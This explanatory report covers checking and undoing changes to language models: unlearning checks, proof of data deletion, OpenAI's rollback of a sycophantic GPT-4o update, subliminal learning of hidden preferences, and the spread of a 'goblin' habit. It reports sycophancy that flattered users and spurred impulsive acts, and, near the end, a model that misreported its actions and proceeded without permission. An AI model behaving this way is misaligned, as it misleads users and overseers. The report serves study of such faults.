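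Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the first round of training changes which version of a behaviour the model is most likely to produce, and this change can persist after the behaviour itself has become rare. Suppose a model politely declines 2% of certain requests, using 20 wordings equally often. After training and reversal it again declines 2% of them, but always in the one wording from the training data. A test that counts refusals finds no difference. In the simplest version of the theory, the strength of new training's effect depends on how much the training data overlaps with the model's own refusals. If the data contains only that wording, the overlap is 1/20 for the original model and 1 for the one that was trained and reversed.

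As with unlearned knowledge, how quickly the ability returns means little unless the developer also tests a model that never had the change. A very short test may also end before the ability returns.

### Checks that work without the original model

Some checks need the reference model itself, but a developer who prepares in time can often make do with less.

| Check | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
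| File comparison | The hash of the reference file |
| Agreement and KL divergence | The reference model, or its saved probabilities for the test prompts |
| Whether the change still acts | Prompts on which it used to act |
| Other abilities | Earlier answers to the same tests |
| Activations | The reference model or, for narrow fine-tuning, possibly an older ancestor |
| Relearning speed | A model that never had the change, or similar facts that are new to this model |

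An ancestor may be enough for the activation check because narrow fine-tuning leaves such a strong trace. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their study using versions of two models from before chat training. The agent did about as well as before, although the differences now also included the effects of chat training.

For the relearning test, a developer without a comparison model could use invented facts of the same kind as a baseline. If the model relearns 100 deleted birthdays much faster than it learns 100 made-up ones, it probably still contained some of the deleted ones. This comparison is rough because real names may be easier to learn than invented ones.

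The company that downloaded a secretly edited model can check whether a known false answer is gone and whether the model still does well on standard tests. But it has no copy of the original, so it can't measure how closely the repaired model matches it. It could compare the repaired model with a stand-in, such as the reference model that Jiang and colleagues made by deleting the largest components, but a high score would show only that the repaired model resembles the stand-in.

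No check of a model's weights can prove that its developer never used certain data. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and training on a private record would raise it to 0.53. Training on two harmless records that raise it by 0.01 and 0.02 gives the same result, so someone who sees only the 0.53 can't tell which records the developer used. Such a coincidence is much less likely across billions of weights, but the final weights still contain no list of the training data. If a model recites a private record word for word, that is good evidence that its training data contained the record, but the data may also have contained records the model doesn't recite.

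Abdullah X therefore makes a claim about the procedure, citing a 2022 argument by Thudi and colleagues. His records identify the starting checkpoint, the deletion request, the reduced dataset and the resulting weights, so someone with the same equipment could repeat the process. A regulator who wants proof of deletion should ask for records like these, because the model file alone can't provide it.

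### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

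Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was therefore fully in place for about three days before the rollback began.

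OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release.

The cause was hard to isolate because the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI could go back to the previous version without working out which change was to blame, but doing so presumably also removed any real improvements in the update, such as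 more recent information.

### What a removal doesn't reach

OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model ran on its own servers. Roetzer, commenting for the Marketing AI Institute, pointed out that nobody could roll back an open-source model this way. Its publisher can release a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it can't replace the copies they have already downloaded. It may not know about other models people have built from those copies.

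Models trained on another model's outputs are harder still to trace, because they can pick up that model's habits from text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and other researchers reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. Then they asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

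The original Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One student of a teacher model that favored wolves did so in 50.4%, although it had trained only on numbers. But the effect depended on the training setup and the prompt. With the same system prompt, it was weaker at lower and higher adapter ranks (9.1% at rank 4 and 22.0% at rank 256), and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. Without the system prompt used in training, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%, so a developer who tested the student with a different prompt could have missed the preference. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI's own models, whose fine-tuning procedure isn't public, so it is unclear how far the new explanation applies to them.

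Neither team set out to test removal. However, the teacher's preference for wolves came only from its system prompt, so deleting that prompt restores the teacher completely without changing the student. To remove the student's preference, a developer would have to treat the student as a separate model. Activations can help the developer find the preference. The cat-loving model in Minder and colleagues' study was a student of this kind, and their agent identified its preference from the activation differences without asking it any questions.

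OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar problem in an ordinary product. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often because OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about them while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin". During training, however, the habit also grew in answers written without the personality.

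OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became rarer in answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model then in use. But its successor, GPT-5.5, had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet goblins appeared in its answers more often than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples that contained the words. According to OpenAI, developers reuse models' answers as training data, so a habit rewarded in one model can pass to the next.

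OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool Codex that tells GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins, and it published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The instruction is easy to remove, but it leaves the habit in the model's weights. For later training, the company dropped the faulty reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Such filtering works for a habit with an obvious vocabulary, but it would have missed the preference for wolves, which passed through lists of numbers.

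Withdrawing a model also leaves its answers in articles, software and forum posts that users have already published. Another company may train on those answers years later, and OpenAI can filter only its own training data.

A rollback doesn't undo what users did in the meantime. OpenAI said that the sycophancy episode had made it recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The rollback on Tuesday didn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement over the weekend. Other users may depend on the behaviour that a developer removes. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a novelist whose way of working relied on the company's models complained that everything had changed on 20 August without any announcement. This is one person's impression, and the cause may not have been a change to the model, but the novelist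 had no means of checking. A developer can reduce such problems by announcing removals in advance and keeping the old version available for a while, unless it is dangerous.

Stopping a faulty model before release avoids most of this. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission. Because the public never received the model, OpenAI had no customers to move to another version. OpenAI would still need to keep the model's outputs out of later training data, or the same faults could spread as the goblins did.
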